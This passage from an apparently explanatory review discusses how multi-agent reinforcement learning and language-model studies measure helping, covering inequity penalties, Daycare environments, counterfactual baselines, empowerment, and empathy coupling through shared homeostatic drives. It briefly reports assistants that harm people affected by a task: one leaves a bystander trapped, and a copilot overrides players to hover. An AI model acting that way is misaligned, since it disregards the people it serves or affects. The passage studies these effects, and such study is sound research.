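These are upper limits, because the penalty stops when the short agent catches up or the episode ends. But they don't need long to take effect. Agent A has lost more than it gained by the second step, and agent C by the fifth. Discounting doesn't rescue the meal either. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total is still about 29β. The break-even value of β without discounting is 0.025, a tenth of the smallest value that Mao and colleagues used. (Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with a β of 0.05. Their formula also fades old rewards somewhat faster, because it multiplies the smoothing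 number by the discount factor.)

This changes what "cost" means in the experiment. Suppose the tall agent, A, is well ahead, and a trip across the desert makes it miss five fruits while the short agent gains one. The tall agent loses 5 points of environment reward. But missing the fruits also avoids up to 150 points of penalty in its training reward, for a net gain of up to 145, and the short agent's meal avoids up to another 30. Most of the gain comes from not eating, so the tall agent could get the same 145 points by standing in the middle of the desert without helping.

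Helping has one advantage over standing still. The tall agent keeps the whole point for eating a fruit whenever the short agent's running total is at least one fruit higher than its own. Under the printed formula, the tall agent therefore does best by letting the short agent eat first and then catching up. The short agent is bad at picking fruit, so the tall agent's help lets it eat sooner. A wider desert makes this routine take longer but doesn't make helping a loss.

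So Mao and colleagues increased the environment reward that agents lost by helping, but training had taught the agents to maximise a quantity in which that loss counted for little or even as a gain. If the agents trained on the formula as printed, the design itself made them somewhat insensitive to the desert.

### What the three agents did

Mao and colleagues trained one tall agent at each value of β and counted its helping events per episode at each desert size. As the desert widened, helping fell, and agent A consistently helped more than agent B. Agent C did not help at all after any increase in width. As they expected, agents with a stronger penalty for being ahead helped more.

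The formula does not fully explain agent C. A β of 0.25 is well above the break-even point, so C also stood to lose reward by getting ahead of the short agent. It may have learned to eat very little, or it may have kept eating at a loss because it never learned that feeding the short agent would let it eat freely. A count of the fruit each agent ate would help decide between these explanations, but the published results give only helping events.

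Mao and colleagues did not conclude that A was more moral than C. They set two conditions for saying that one agent behaves more morally than another. Its morally relevant behaviour, such as helping, must be less sensitive to cost, and its morally neutral behaviour must still respond sensibly to cost. The second condition excludes agents that are simply inflexible. A volunteer who keeps coming after the date has left looks admirable, but less so if the same person would also queue for three hours for something trivial.

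They did not test any neutral behaviour, so they write that "we cannot conclude anything yet about the moral cognition of the agents". They also doubt that their agents would pass, since the tall agents would probably act the same if the short agent were absent. The abstract that Mao and colleagues presented at a workshop on AI and moral philosophy reports the helping result without this reservation, so people who read only the abstract could think the finding is stronger than it is.

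The penalty gives a specific reason to worry about the missing test. With a high β, a tall agent that is ahead loses little reward by missing a meal, whatever it does with the time. Agent A might cross the desert more readily than agent C to carry fruit to the short agent, but it might also do so to fetch a worthless stone. β is supposed to represent concern for others, but it could make the agent more willing to miss meals for any purpose.

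### Other reasons the curves could differ

With only one agent at each β, the differences between agents could be due to chance. Training starts from random connection strengths and involves random events, so two agents with the same β can end up behaving differently. If β had no effect, three agents would still fall in the predicted order one time in six. Running more episodes with the same three agents gives a better estimate of how each one behaves, but doesn't show how another agent with the same β would behave. For comparison, Mohamed and colleagues trained each of their selected designs from scratch eight times.

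Longer trips also leave less time for helping. Suppose, as an invented example, that an episode lasts 1,000 steps and each act of help takes 20 steps plus two for every row of desert. A tall agent that did nothing but help would manage 50 helping events with no desert and 16 with a desert of size 20. The number of helping events would fall by about two thirds even though the agent never declined to help. To separate willingness from time, an experimenter could divide the number of helping events by the largest number possible at that desert size, or offer the agent a single choice between helping and eating.

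Helping a lot is different from being insensitive to cost. Suppose one agent helps 12 times without a desert and 6 times with the widest one, while another helps 4 times and then 3. The first agent helps more in both conditions, but its helping drops by half and the other's by only a quarter. Cost insensitivity concerns the drop, so the second agent is less sensitive to cost. An agent that never helps has a flat curve. Mao and colleagues compare A with B by citing how much A helped, which doesn't establish that A's helping fell less steeply. Agent C is a clearer case because it stopped helping.

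### Daycare, the public version

A researcher repeating the experiment might start from Daycare, a version of the environment in *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a public collection of multi-agent test worlds. In Daycare, the tall agent is a parent and the short agent is a child. The fruit, the plants and the limits on what each can see are much the same, but Daycare adds an important rule. If the child goes 200 steps without eating, it has a tantrum and leaves the game for 100 steps, during which the parent earns nothing from eating.

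This gives the parent a selfish reason to help. If the child never ate on its own, a parent that ignored it would earn points in only 200 of every 300 steps. A parent that fed it just in time would lose only the steps spent on feeding. Feeding the child once every 200 steps would therefore earn the parent more points than ignoring it, as long as each feeding took fewer than about 67 steps. Up to that limit, an agent that considered the child only as a threat to its own meals would learn to help.

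*Melting Pot 2.0* includes four test scenarios for Daycare, which pair a trained agent with a scripted partner. Two of them test the parent. In one, the child keeps reaching for the fruit it wants until it gets it or has a tantrum. In the other, the child gives up after a few failures and tries elsewhere, so the parent should help only now and then. Comparing the parent's behavior in the two could show whether it adjusts its help to the child's need. But the standard score is the trained agent's own average reward, so a parent that eats a lot scores high however much it helps.

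meltingpot-pz's *Daycare*, a rewrite for another software library, keeps the tantrum rule. In Softmax's *Daycare*, an online competition between AI policies, the parent instead earns points only when the child eats. A parent that helped across a wide desert would give up environment reward in the 2023 experiment, protect its own later meals in Melting Pot, and earn points in the competition.

### Later studies with language models

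As of late 2026, no published study seems to measure both helping and a matched neutral behaviour in the same agent as the cost of each rises. Two studies of language models come closest.

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) compares how language-model agents play games in a neutral version and in a version with a moral context, but it doesn't test them as the payoff they give up by cooperating rises. All the models cooperated more often in the moral version, and their relative payoffs fell. The change was largest for GPT-4o. This is evidence that the moral context affected what the models did, even when it lowered their payoffs. It doesn't show how much more they would have given up, or whether they would have done the same for a neutral purpose.

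In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) varied what the helper would give up by helping, but did not include a matched neutral behaviour. They made Claude Opus 4.8, a language model from Anthropic, the monitor of a conversation in which one AI agent insults another while asking it for help with code. The monitor could let the conversation continue or intervene. They told it in its instructions how many other conversations would go unreviewed at the end of its shift if it intervened. The monitor always intervened when that number was zero or one. It intervened 68% of the time when the number was 10, 48% at 30 and 18% at 200.

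This design avoids one problem with counting events in the desert. Each point on the curve comes from separate yes-or-no decisions, so a higher price doesn't reduce the number of chances to help. To check that the monitor had registered the price, Cassel and colleagues asked it after the runs with prices from 30 to 200 what constraints it had worked under. All 480 answers mentioned the price.

However, the curve is steeper than it would be with all the data. Cassel and colleagues tried six conversations at every price, but left out of the curve the three in which the monitor intervened at least 80% of the time whatever the price. With all six included, the rate at a price of 200 would be between 49% and 59%, not 18%. They don't establish why the monitor intervened at almost any price in some conversations but not in others.

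Unlike the tall agent, which gave up its own food to help, the monitor also gives up nothing of its own. Instead, other conversations go unreviewed, and some of those might involve agents in more trouble. Cassel and colleagues point out that intervening less as more conversations go unreviewed may be sensible on utilitarian grounds. A monitor that always intervened could be neglecting 200 conversations for the sake of one, so in this setting always intervening is not clearly the more moral response.

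Mao and colleagues left out one comparison, but their set-up could easily be extended to include it. The same monitor could review conversations in which nobody is insulted but the code is badly formatted, with the same penalties for intervening. Suppose that, with no penalty, it corrected formatting as reliably as it stopped abuse, but at a penalty of 3 it no longer corrected formatting, while at 10 it still stopped most abuse. General inflexibility would then no longer explain why it kept intervening against abuse.

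## Deciding from behaviour that one agent helped another

Mao and colleagues counted help only when three steps involving the same fruit happened in a fixed order. Other researchers count whatever a helper does while its partner is in need, or measure how much better off the partner ends up, sometimes compared with what would have happened otherwise. The same act can count as help under one rule but not another, so a claim that one agent helped another is hard to interpret without knowing which rule was used.

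### Counting acts

A fixed sequence of actions is the easiest rule to apply, because it requires only a log of which agent did what to which object, and no record of how well either agent was doing. However, the researcher has to foresee every form that help might take. Suppose the tall agent had learned to eat only from the trees, leaving the shrubs that the short agent can reach. The short agent would have eaten better, but the researcher would have counted no helping events.

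A rule that counts acts done while the recipient is in need, such as Sanyal's help rate, requires a record of the recipient's energy and a list of the acts that count as help. Coincidence can inflate the result. If a recipient is hungry 80% of the time, about 80% of acts done at random moments will happen while it is hungry.

Need can also mean being unable to do something. *Smart Help* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) simulates a household in which the recipient has limits on how high it can reach, how much it can lift and whether it can open or switch on appliances. The recipient needs help with a goal, such as opening a microwave, if the goal is beyond its abilities. The paper's "helping rate" is how often the helper helps when the recipient needs it. Its "helping necessity" is the share of the helper's completed goals that the recipient couldn't have completed alone. A helper that takes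 over the whole task does well on helping rate but badly on helping necessity.

In training, the helper earned 20 points for completing a goal but lost 30 if the recipient could have completed it without help, so unnecessary help left it 10 points worse off. Helping necessity was 0.498 with this penalty and 0.455 without it, while the helping rate and the share of tasks completed barely changed. The gain is small, and its exact meaning is unclear. Under the published formula, helping necessity is zero in any run where the task fails, so it can't exceed the share of tasks completed. The reported 0.498 is higher than that share, which was 0.483, so Cao and colleagues presumably calculated it in some other way.

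### Measuring the change in the recipient

Instead of listing which acts count as help, a researcher can measure the recipient's outcome before and after the helper acts and take the difference. This requires only two measurements, but it gives the wrong answer whenever the outcome would have changed anyway. Suppose a recipient's energy falls from 0.30 to 0.25 after a helper feeds it, and would have fallen to 0.10 without the food. The subtraction gives a loss of 0.05, although the food left the recipient 0.15 better off. If a recipient picks its own fruit while another agent walks past, the subtraction counts the meal as help from the passer-by.

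Comparing the act with a baseline corrects both errors:

B(a) = E[G_R | s, a] − E[G_R | s, a₀]

Here s is the state when the helper acts, a is the helper's act, a₀ is a default act, G_R is the recipient's discounted return from then on, and E is the average over possible futures. In a simulation, the experimenter can save the state, run the simulation from it many times with each act, and subtract the recipient's average return under the default act from its average under the helper's act. With only a recording, the experimenter has to use a model to estimate the average under the default act.

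Engineers who train teams of agents use a similar subtraction to work out what each member contributed. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017) describes the difference reward, which is the team's reward minus the reward it would have received if one agent had taken a default action and the others had acted as before. Keeping the others' actions fixed doesn't work well for measuring help over several steps. If a helper opens a door, the recipient benefits only by going through it, so the experimenter has to let the recipient choose new actions in each branch.

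An action can also help on average but harm some individuals. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive, 30 percentage points more than no treatment. But the second treatment kills some patients who would have recovered without it, and they make up 10% of all patients. Outcome statistics alone can't reveal this, because nobody observes the same patient both treated and untreated. In a simulation, the experimenter can often observe both outcomes by running it with and without the action, using the same random events.

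### The choice of default

Suppose a helper is standing in a narrow passage between a recipient and an orchard. If the helper steps aside, the recipient collects 8 fruits. If it stays put, the recipient finds only 4 on its own side. With no helper there, the recipient doesn't have to wait and collects 9. The helper normally steps aside three times out of four, so the recipient averages 7.

| Default | Recipient's return under the default | Benefit of stepping aside |
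|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing (staying put) | 4 | +4 |
| The helper's usual policy | 7 | +1 |
| Being absent | 9 | −1 |

Depending on the default, stepping aside counts as a large benefit, a small one or a slight harm. If the default is the helper's usual policy, then, oddly, the more reliably the agent helps, the less benefit each act of help appears to have. If the helper always stepped aside, the benefit would appear to be zero.

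Comparing an agent's action with its own usual behaviour would hide habitual help, because the baseline would already include that help. Two methods for training teams make this comparison, which is harmless for that purpose. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* uses the average over an agent's own policy as the baseline, so that the agent can learn which of its actions are better than its average. Huang (2026), in *Self-Evolving Default Action in Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Cooperative Continuous Control*, draws the default action from the agent's own past actions, partly because choosing one by hand takes detailed knowledge of each task.

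Sometimes the right default depends on what the agent ought to do. In an example from Richens and colleagues, a passer-by with no duty of care leaves a patient untreated, and the patient dies. The natural default is not treating, so the passer-by fails to benefit the patient but does no harm. A doctor who withholds treatment that guidelines require does harm the patient, because the default is then treatment. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) concludes that a customer who leaves no tip harms the waiter if receiving a tip is the default, and accepts that reasonable people can disagree about defaults. A gridworld contains no duties unless the experimenter writes them in, so the simulation alone cannot determine which default is right.

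The default also matters for interpreting published results. In *Learning to Assist Agents by Observing Them* (Keurulainen, Westerlund and colleagues, 2021), a helper watches parts of a walker's earlier trips to infer which of four goals the walker prefers, and can then open a shortcut through a wall. The helper earns the walker's reward, minus a penalty if it opens the wall. The best helpers that had to infer the goal achieved a mean return of −4.59, compared with −5.85 when the wall was always closed and −5.19 when it was always open.

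Compared with leaving the wall closed, these helpers improved the walker's own return by at least 1.26. Compared with always opening it, the mean return was 0.60 higher, but only because the helper avoided penalties by leaving the wall closed when a shortcut was of little use. The walker didn't benefit from this, since a shortcut can't make the shortest route longer, and a walker that takes the shortest route therefore does at least as well with the wall always open.

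### Helping without knowing the goal

The baseline formula needs the recipient's return, which the experimenter can't calculate without knowing what the recipient is trying to achieve. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, instead train a helper to increase the number of things the recipient could do next, on the grounds that having more options is useful for most goals. They estimate the recipient's choice in three ways:

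- Discrete choice is the number of different states the recipient can reach in n steps.
- Entropic choice is −Σ p(s′) log p(s′), where p(s′) is the probability that the recipient is in state s′ after n steps. It is high when many states are about equally likely.
- Immediate choice is −Σ π(a) log π(a), where π(a) is the probability that the recipient takes action a next. It equals one-step entropic choice if each action leads to a different state.

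Suppose a recipient at a crossroads can move to any of four squares, so its discrete choice is 4. If it is equally likely to go to each, its entropic choice is 2 bits. If it goes to one of them 97% of the time and to each of the others 1% of the time, its entropic choice drops to about 0.24 bits. The two entropy measures therefore count indecision as freedom, and a recipient that heads straight for the only good tree scores lower than one that wanders between four bare trees.

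The estimates also need different data. A researcher can estimate discrete and entropic choice by watching how states follow one another, though counting states becomes impractical in large worlds. Estimating immediate choice requires the probabilities of the recipient's next actions. Franzmeyer and colleagues took these directly from the recipient's policy in their two larger experiments, instead of having the helper estimate them.

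In the simplest experiment, the recipient can reach an apple only through a door that stays open while the helper stands on a switch. Helpers learned to stand there if they were trained to look far enough ahead and to give enough weight to later steps. In a foraging game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. With a partner that moved at random, the recipient earned 4% of the maximum reward and had 19% of the maximum immediate choice. With a cooperative partner, these rose to 94% and 55%. A helper rewarded only for the recipient's immediate choice did about as well as one rewarded for the apples. In a game of tag, three helpers rewarded for the recipient's immediate choice protected it from its pursuers better than helpers trained on the recipient's reward. This may be because the recipient's options change at every step, while it is caught only occasionally.

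Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, use empowerment, which measures how much control an agent's actions give it over its future state:

E(s) = max I(A; S_T | s)

A is a sequence of T actions, S_T is the state at the end, and I is their mutual information, or how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the final state. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. If the effects of actions are certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. A recipient that is walled in has an empowerment of zero, and one that can reach eight states has 3 bits. Opening a second door to the same room does not increase empowerment, and neither does a wind that blows the recipient about at random, although the wind would increase its entropic choice.

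To compute empowerment, the experimenter needs a model or simulator for trying out the recipient's actions. Du and colleagues did this in a grid where heavy blocks surrounded a simulated person, and an assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see the person's goal. An assistant that increased empowerment always got the person to the goal, in 4.8 steps on average. An assistant that tried to infer the goal was faster, at 2.6 steps, when it had only two candidate goals, one of them correct. But when the true goal wasn't among the candidates, it succeeded only 55% of the time, because it sometimes pushed a block onto the goal.

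In another experiment, 20 people played a game in which they land a spacecraft. A software copilot could alter their commands but couldn't see the landing site. Players landed successfully 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% of the time with one that also earned a small bonus for the spread of final positions over ten random trials, a simplified measure.

### When more options are not what the recipient wants

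In the landing game, a copilot with too large a bonus tended to override the player and hover. Hovering keeps every landing site within reach, but the player wants to land on one of them. Franzmeyer and colleagues found a similar failure when they put the apple in a dead end. A helper that looked only a short way ahead, but gave later steps high weight, stood at the entrance and kept the recipient out, because an agent in a dead end has few places to go. Helpers that looked further ahead stayed out of the way.

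The empowerment method's results also depended on the horizon. The agent using it opened the door only when it looked three steps ahead, but then it also blocked the dead end, so none of the horizons tested worked in both cases. Franzmeyer and colleagues could tell which settings worked because they knew where the apple was. A researcher who didn't know the recipient's goal could not check this.

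*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) reports that the older empowerment method did worse than a helper that moved at random once the grid contained five or more blocks. In one kitchen of the cooking game Overcooked, the pair scored 5 with the older method, 69 with a random helper and 91 with the paper's own method. The paper's method calculates "effective empowerment" from the person's usual behaviour instead of the best possible behaviour, so options the person would never use count for less. The paper also gives an example where empowerment would be the wrong aim. A family that decides to have a child will have fewer choices of holiday, but an assistant should not try to stop them having one.

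Giving one agent more options can also take them from another. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to help one user and compared a bystander's effective empowerment with what it had when the assistant moved at random. The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the randomly generated grids, depending on the assistant's abilities and objective. In one grid, the bystander started trapped in a corner by a box, and the assistant learned to leave it there because freeing it would never help the user. Yang and colleagues call this disempowerment by omission. It counts as a loss because an assistant moving at random sometimes moves the box. If the baseline were an assistant that did nothing, there would be no measured loss.

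Most of these helpers have no other task. The helper in Franzmeyer and colleagues' experiments has no food to collect, so it gives up no environment reward by standing on a switch, though they call it altruistic. Cao and colleagues start from a reward that includes the helper's own goals, then remove that part because their helper has none. Keurulainen's helper is penalised for opening the wall, but has no other task to neglect. These experiments show that agents can learn to be useful without being told the recipient's goal, but they provide little evidence of whether the agents would help at the expense of goals of their own.

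### The same five cases under every rule

Five invented cases show where the rules disagree:

- **Accident:** A hungry recipient fails to grasp a fruit. The other agent picks the fruit to eat, lets it slip, and the recipient eats it.
- **Own path:** An agent pushes a box aside to reach its own food, and a hungry recipient stuck behind the box gets through to food as well.
- **Failed help:** A helper drops a fruit beside a hungry recipient, but another agent takes it.
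- **Standing aside:** A helper keeps out of a passage while a hungry recipient walks through it to food.
- **Unneeded help:** A hungry recipient misses a fruit that it would have got on its next try, two steps later. The helper picks the fruit and drops it for the recipient, which eats it at once.

| Case | Fixed fruit sequence | Act during need | Rise in outcome | Rise over a baseline | More options |
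|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | Help | Help | Help | Help, compared with doing nothing | Help, if food lets the recipient do more |
| Own path | Not help | Help | Help | Help compared with doing nothing, but not with the usual policy | Help |
| Failed help | Not help | Help, if attempts count | Not help | Help by expected return, but not by actual return | Help, briefly |
| Standing aside | Not help | Help, if staying away counts as an act | Help | Help, if the default is blocking | Help, if the default is blocking |
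| Unneeded help | Help | Help if need means hunger, but not if it means inability | Help | Barely | Barely |

No rule excludes the accident, because none depends on why the fruit fell. The usual-policy default excludes the path that an agent clears for itself, since the agent would have cleared it anyway, but it would also exclude a path that an agent always clears for others. A better test is to move the agent's own food to the near side of the box and see whether the agent still pushes the box aside.

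Whether a failed attempt counts as help depends on whether the experimenter uses expected or actual returns. If the fruit had a 70% chance of reaching the recipient when the helper dropped it, the expected benefit was positive even though the recipient got nothing. Expected return is a fairer way to judge the helper's decision, though actual return better measures what the recipient gained.

Only the baseline rule measures the benefit of unneeded help sensibly. With a discount factor of 0.99, a fruit worth 1 point now is worth 0.98 if it arrives two steps later, so handing it over now has a benefit of 0.02, whereas the fixed sequence counts the help in full.

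### Controls for by-products

No rule applied to a single run can distinguish deliberate help from a lucky side effect, so simulations need controls like those in the animal experiments.

One control is to remove the recipient and count how often the helper still does its part of the act, such as picking a yellow fruit and dropping it. If an agent drops 40 fruits per run with a recipient present and 36 with none, the recipient's presence explains at most a few of the drops. But removing the recipient also leaves the helper more food and space, which could change its behaviour for reasons unrelated to helping.

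An experimenter can avoid that problem by leaving the recipient in place but removing its need for help, either by keeping its energy full or by giving it the ability to do the task alone, while keeping its position and movements as similar as possible. In the food-passing task of *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), agents trained in an "affective" condition learned to pass food often, but only those in a "full empathy" condition clearly learned to pass it selectively, when the partner most needed it. Cao and colleagues left this control out of their final test by excluding seven combinations of task and ability in which the recipient could finish by itself, so the helper never faced a task where it should have done nothing.

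The experimenter can also give the helper a false signal of need, such as by making a well-fed partner appear hungry and a starving one appear full. An agent that relies on the signal will feed the wrong partner. If it still feeds the starving one, it must be using other information, such as how the partner moves. If its behaviour doesn't change with either the signal or the partner's real energy, the food it passes is a by-product of something else. Sanyal ran a version of this control by shuffling the partner signal, and the helping stopped. In such runs, the experimenter should score what the helper did rather than what the recipient gained. Food has little benefit for a partner that is already full, so the baseline rule would give almost no credit to an agent that responded perfectly to the signal.

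## Observing another's need and being rewarded for meeting it

Sending a helper false signals of need can show whether it responds to its partner, but not why it learned to. Yoshida and Man compared two possible causes of helping: seeing that a partner is short of energy, and losing reward when it is. Only the second led to helping. Much of this result follows from how they defined reward, although it sounds like a finding about empathy.

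### Reward as the reduction of a shortfall

In most reinforcement learning, the designer decides what earns points. Homeostatic reinforcement learning instead derives reward from the state of a simulated body. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, start from a set point, which is the ideal level of some bodily quantity such as blood sugar. The drive, D, grows as the body moves away from the set point, and the reward for an event is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

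r = D(before) − D(after)

In Yoshida and Man's corridor world, the set point for energy is 0, the drive is the energy level squared, and the reward is 100 times the fall in drive. Each item of food adds 0.1 to an agent's energy. An agent that eats at −0.3 cuts its drive from 0.09 to 0.04 and earns 5 points. At −0.1 it earns 1 point, and at +0.05 it loses 2 because the food takes it further from the set point. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, recommend defining reward by the fall in drive because standard theory leaves the choice of rewards to the designer and doesn't explain why food has value to an animal.

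Keramati and Gutkin proved that an agent which maximises its discounted reward also minimises its discounted distance from the set point. The proof requires a discount factor γ below 1. Writing out the return and collecting terms shows why:

G = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

D₀ is the current drive, and the second bracket adds up the later drives. With γ = 0.99, every later shortfall lowers the return a little. As γ approaches 1, these shortfalls stop affecting the return, because the agent regains on recovery whatever it lost while getting hungry. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to a hill walk in which each step down earns points and each step up loses them. The total depends only on where the walk starts and finishes, however long the walker stays near the top.

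### Three worlds and four conditions

Yoshida and Man trained agents in three worlds, the first of which was the food-passing task. The second is a corridor of five squares, with the partner stuck at the left end and food at the right. The possessor can eat the food there or carry it to the partner. Each agent loses 0.003 energy per step, and the run ends if either agent's energy leaves the range from −1 to 1. Picking up food, delivering it and walking back takes ten steps, and one item replaces the energy an agent loses in 33 steps, so the possessor has plenty of time to feed both.

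The third world is an open field where both agents can move, collect food, eat it and pass it to each other. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 can't move. At every step, each agent also has a 1 in 2,000 chance of an accident that drops its energy to that level, after which it depends on the other agent to bring it food.

Yoshida and Man named their conditions after two kinds of empathy that psychologists distinguish. Cognitive empathy is working out what state another is in, and affective empathy is sharing that state.

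| Condition | Agent observes the partner's energy | Agent's drive includes half the partner's |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Cognitive | Yes | No |
| Affective | No | Yes |
| Full | Yes | Yes |

They ran each condition 20 times. In all three worlds, runs were short in the none and cognitive conditions, because one agent soon collapsed, and much longer in the affective and full conditions. Their earlier workshop paper, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, reported the same pattern and concluded that prosocial behaviour needs some motivation beyond an agent's own homeostasis.

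### Half of the partner's reward

Because reward is the fall in drive, adding half the partner's drive to the possessor's splits the reward into two parts:

r = (fall in own drive) + 0.5 × (fall in partner's drive) = r_possessor + 0.5 r_partner

Here r_partner is the reward the partner would earn from its own body. The affective and full conditions therefore give the possessor a reward equal to half its partner's. Mohamed and colleagues list adding others' rewards to an agent's own as a standard way to get learning agents to cooperate. Yoshida and Man arrived at the same training signal from a theory of bodily regulation.

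By the same formula, the best rule in the food-passing task, looking one step ahead, is for the possessor to pass only when its partner's energy is low and its own is not. In that case, passing cuts the partner's drive by ten times the expected rise in the possessor's own, so it is immediately rewarding at any weight above 0.1. If both are low, passing brings half as much reward as eating. If both are high, each action protects one agent from a possible drop in energy, and protecting the partner brings half as much reward.

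A possessor that can't observe the partner's energy can't follow this rule, so passing was clearly selective only in the full condition. Observation made a difference to these agents only when the partner's energy affected their reward.

Yoshida and Man tested only one weight, 0.5, so their results don't show how small a weight would have been enough. The one-step calculation suggests that a much smaller one would have been enough in the food-passing task.

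### Reading need from expressions

So far the simulation had given agents their partner's exact energy, which no animal could observe. In a further experiment, each agent displayed an "expression" of five numbers. A fixed neural network with random connections, the same for both agents, computed the expression from the agent's energy. The possessor trained a decoder to recover its own energy from its own expression, then applied the decoder to its partner's expression.

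The table gives the average number of steps per run in the corridor world. The untrained decoders had random connections.

| What the possessor had | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Observation of the raw expression | 356 | 368 |
| Observation of the decoded energy | 342 | 295 |
| Coupling only | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Coupling and the raw expression | 2,625 | 1,125 |
| Coupling and the decoded energy | 2,812 | 1,182 |

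A partner that starts at the set point and gets no food takes about 333 steps to reach −1. The runs with observation alone lasted about that long, so the possessors apparently did almost nothing for their partners. With coupling and a trained decoder, runs lasted an average of 2,147 ± 558 steps. Adding observation raised the average to 2,812 ± 368, but the margins of error overlap.

Coupling also worked fairly well with an untrained decoder, which Yoshida and Man didn't expect. They suggest that this has to do with energy being a continuous quantity in the corridor, since the effect was absent in the food-passing task. A random decoder still produces a number that changes gradually as the partner's energy changes. Luck is a plausible explanation, because feeding the partner earns reward only if that number happens to move towards zero when the partner eats. Some runs would then succeed and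 others fail, which fits the very wide margins (1,125 ± 802 in one case).

The decoder depends on the partner expressing hunger in the same way as the possessor. Mohamed and colleagues (October 2026) use a similar method in richer games, where each agent learns to predict its own reward and applies the prediction to what it sees others do. When two of five agents valued apples twice as much as the rest, the others could estimate only what an apple would have been worth to themselves. The agents still cooperated, but no version accounted for the difference in value when dividing the apples.

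### Whether observation alone could have led to helping

In the food-passing task and the corridor, an uncoupled possessor's reward depends only on its own energy, and the partner can't do anything for it in return. Its best policy is therefore the same whether or not it observes the partner's energy. Yoshida and Man make half of this argument when they show that an uncoupled possessor always does best to eat. The failure of the cognitive condition in these two worlds is a check that training worked as expected, but it isn't evidence that observing need is too weak a motive in general.

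An uncoupled possessor could still have a hidden incentive to keep its partner alive, because the partner's collapse ends the run and with it the possessor's chance of further reward. With homeostatic reward, this incentive is weak. By the formula for G, the possessor's future gain can never exceed its current drive, so a possessor at its set point can expect nothing better than zero from carrying on, and it gets zero if the run ends. The incentive would have been strong if Yoshida and Man had given their agents a point for every step survived. Sanyal removed the incentive by letting the run continue, and he had more reason to worry about it. His agent is scored on its bodily state at every step, not just on the change since the last one, so an early end could have lost it points.

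The open field is different because a rescued partner could later rescue the agent, so a self-interested agent might gain by helping. But with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a 1 in 2,000 chance of an accident at each future step adds up to only about a twentieth of the weight of an accident now. The rescuer also benefits only if its partner has already learned to rescue others. It is therefore unsurprising that uncoupled agents in the field didn't learn to help.

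Observation can be enough when a partner's response comes sooner and more reliably. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained purely self-interested agents to play 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma. The agents faced another learner in half of their games and a randomly chosen fixed strategy in the other half, and had to work out which from their opponent's moves. They learned to cooperate with one another.

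The agents ended up defecting when Weis and colleagues told them at the start whom they were facing, or trained them only against other learners. Weis and colleagues suggest that cooperation emerged otherwise because an opponent can pressure an agent that adapts to it during a game. Each learner pressed the other to cooperate more, which led to mutual cooperation. No agent's reward included the other's reward. What the agents observed mattered because it predicted how the other would treat them.

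Mohamed and colleagues provide a contrasting case in the game Escape Room. If at least three of five agents pull a lever at the same time, losing 1 point each, a door opens and every agent standing at it gets 10. Ordinary learners could see the whole room, including who was at the door, but never learned to pull the lever. Among agents that also gave weight to their estimates of others' rewards, the best reached the highest possible group score. As in the corridor, pulling the lever benefits only others, so an ordinary learner has no use for the information.

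### A planner with the partner's distress built in

Sanyal rebuilt the comparison in a system simple enough to take apart. His agent uses a hand-written controller that Sanyal (2026), in *ReCoN-Ipsundrum*, had designed for a single agent. Before each move the agent simulates possible sequences of actions and chooses the one with the best predicted internal state. The score adds up four quantities over the simulated steps:

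J = 2.0V − 1.2A − 0.8N − 0.4B

V is valence, or how close the body is to its set point. A is arousal, which rises with unexpected changes and demands on the body. N is a sensory signal that lingers after a stimulus, and B is a measure of bodily shortfall. The partner's state enters through what Sanyal calls coupled distress:

d = d_self + λ · d_other

Each d on the right is an agent's shortfall below its set point, and λ is the weight on others.

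For the usual starting energies in the one-step food task, Sanyal calculated that the possessor eats the food if λ is below about 0.91 and passes it if λ is higher. The threshold is high because passing takes about as much energy from the possessor as it gives to the partner. If only energy counted, λ would have to be about 1. The arousal term favours passing a little even without coupling, which helps explain why a slightly lower λ is enough.

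In the second task, the possessor starts in the middle of a corridor with food at the left end, the partner at the right end and a hazard in the centre. It fetches the food and eats it unless it has coupling, in which case it carries the food across and passes it on at step 9, and the partner finishes with 0.27 energy instead of 0.02. Possessors that could observe the partner but had no coupling behaved exactly like those that couldn't observe it. Sanyal acknowledges that this was inevitable, because setting λ to zero removes the only path by which partner information can affect the score. Behaviour was also identical across the 64 random seeds he ran for each condition, so each result amounts to one very reliable observation.

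He then found that switching off the coupling stopped the coupled agent from helping in both tasks, as did replacing the partner's energy signal with an incorrect one. The first result adds little, because switching off the coupling recreates the uncoupled agent, with exactly the same scores in the food task. The second is more informative because it shows that the agent needs accurate information about its partner and doesn't pass food just because it has an extra input. But this test was weak if the false signal showed a well-fed partner, because the agent would then have had no distress to relieve and so no reason to help.

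Coupling also failed to produce helping when the metabolic load was higher. Sanyal varied this load, which sets how much energy the agents use at rest and when moving, and how much they get from food. Under low load, the corridor possessor helped at every coupling he tried from 0.25 to 1, but it never helped under medium or high load. He describes this as a limit on feasibility, but the possessor may have been unable to complete a rescue or may have scored better by looking after itself. A delivery takes nine steps and the planner looks only ten ahead, so there is little room for delay. Forcing the possessor to make the delivery and checking how the partner fared would help separate the two explanations.

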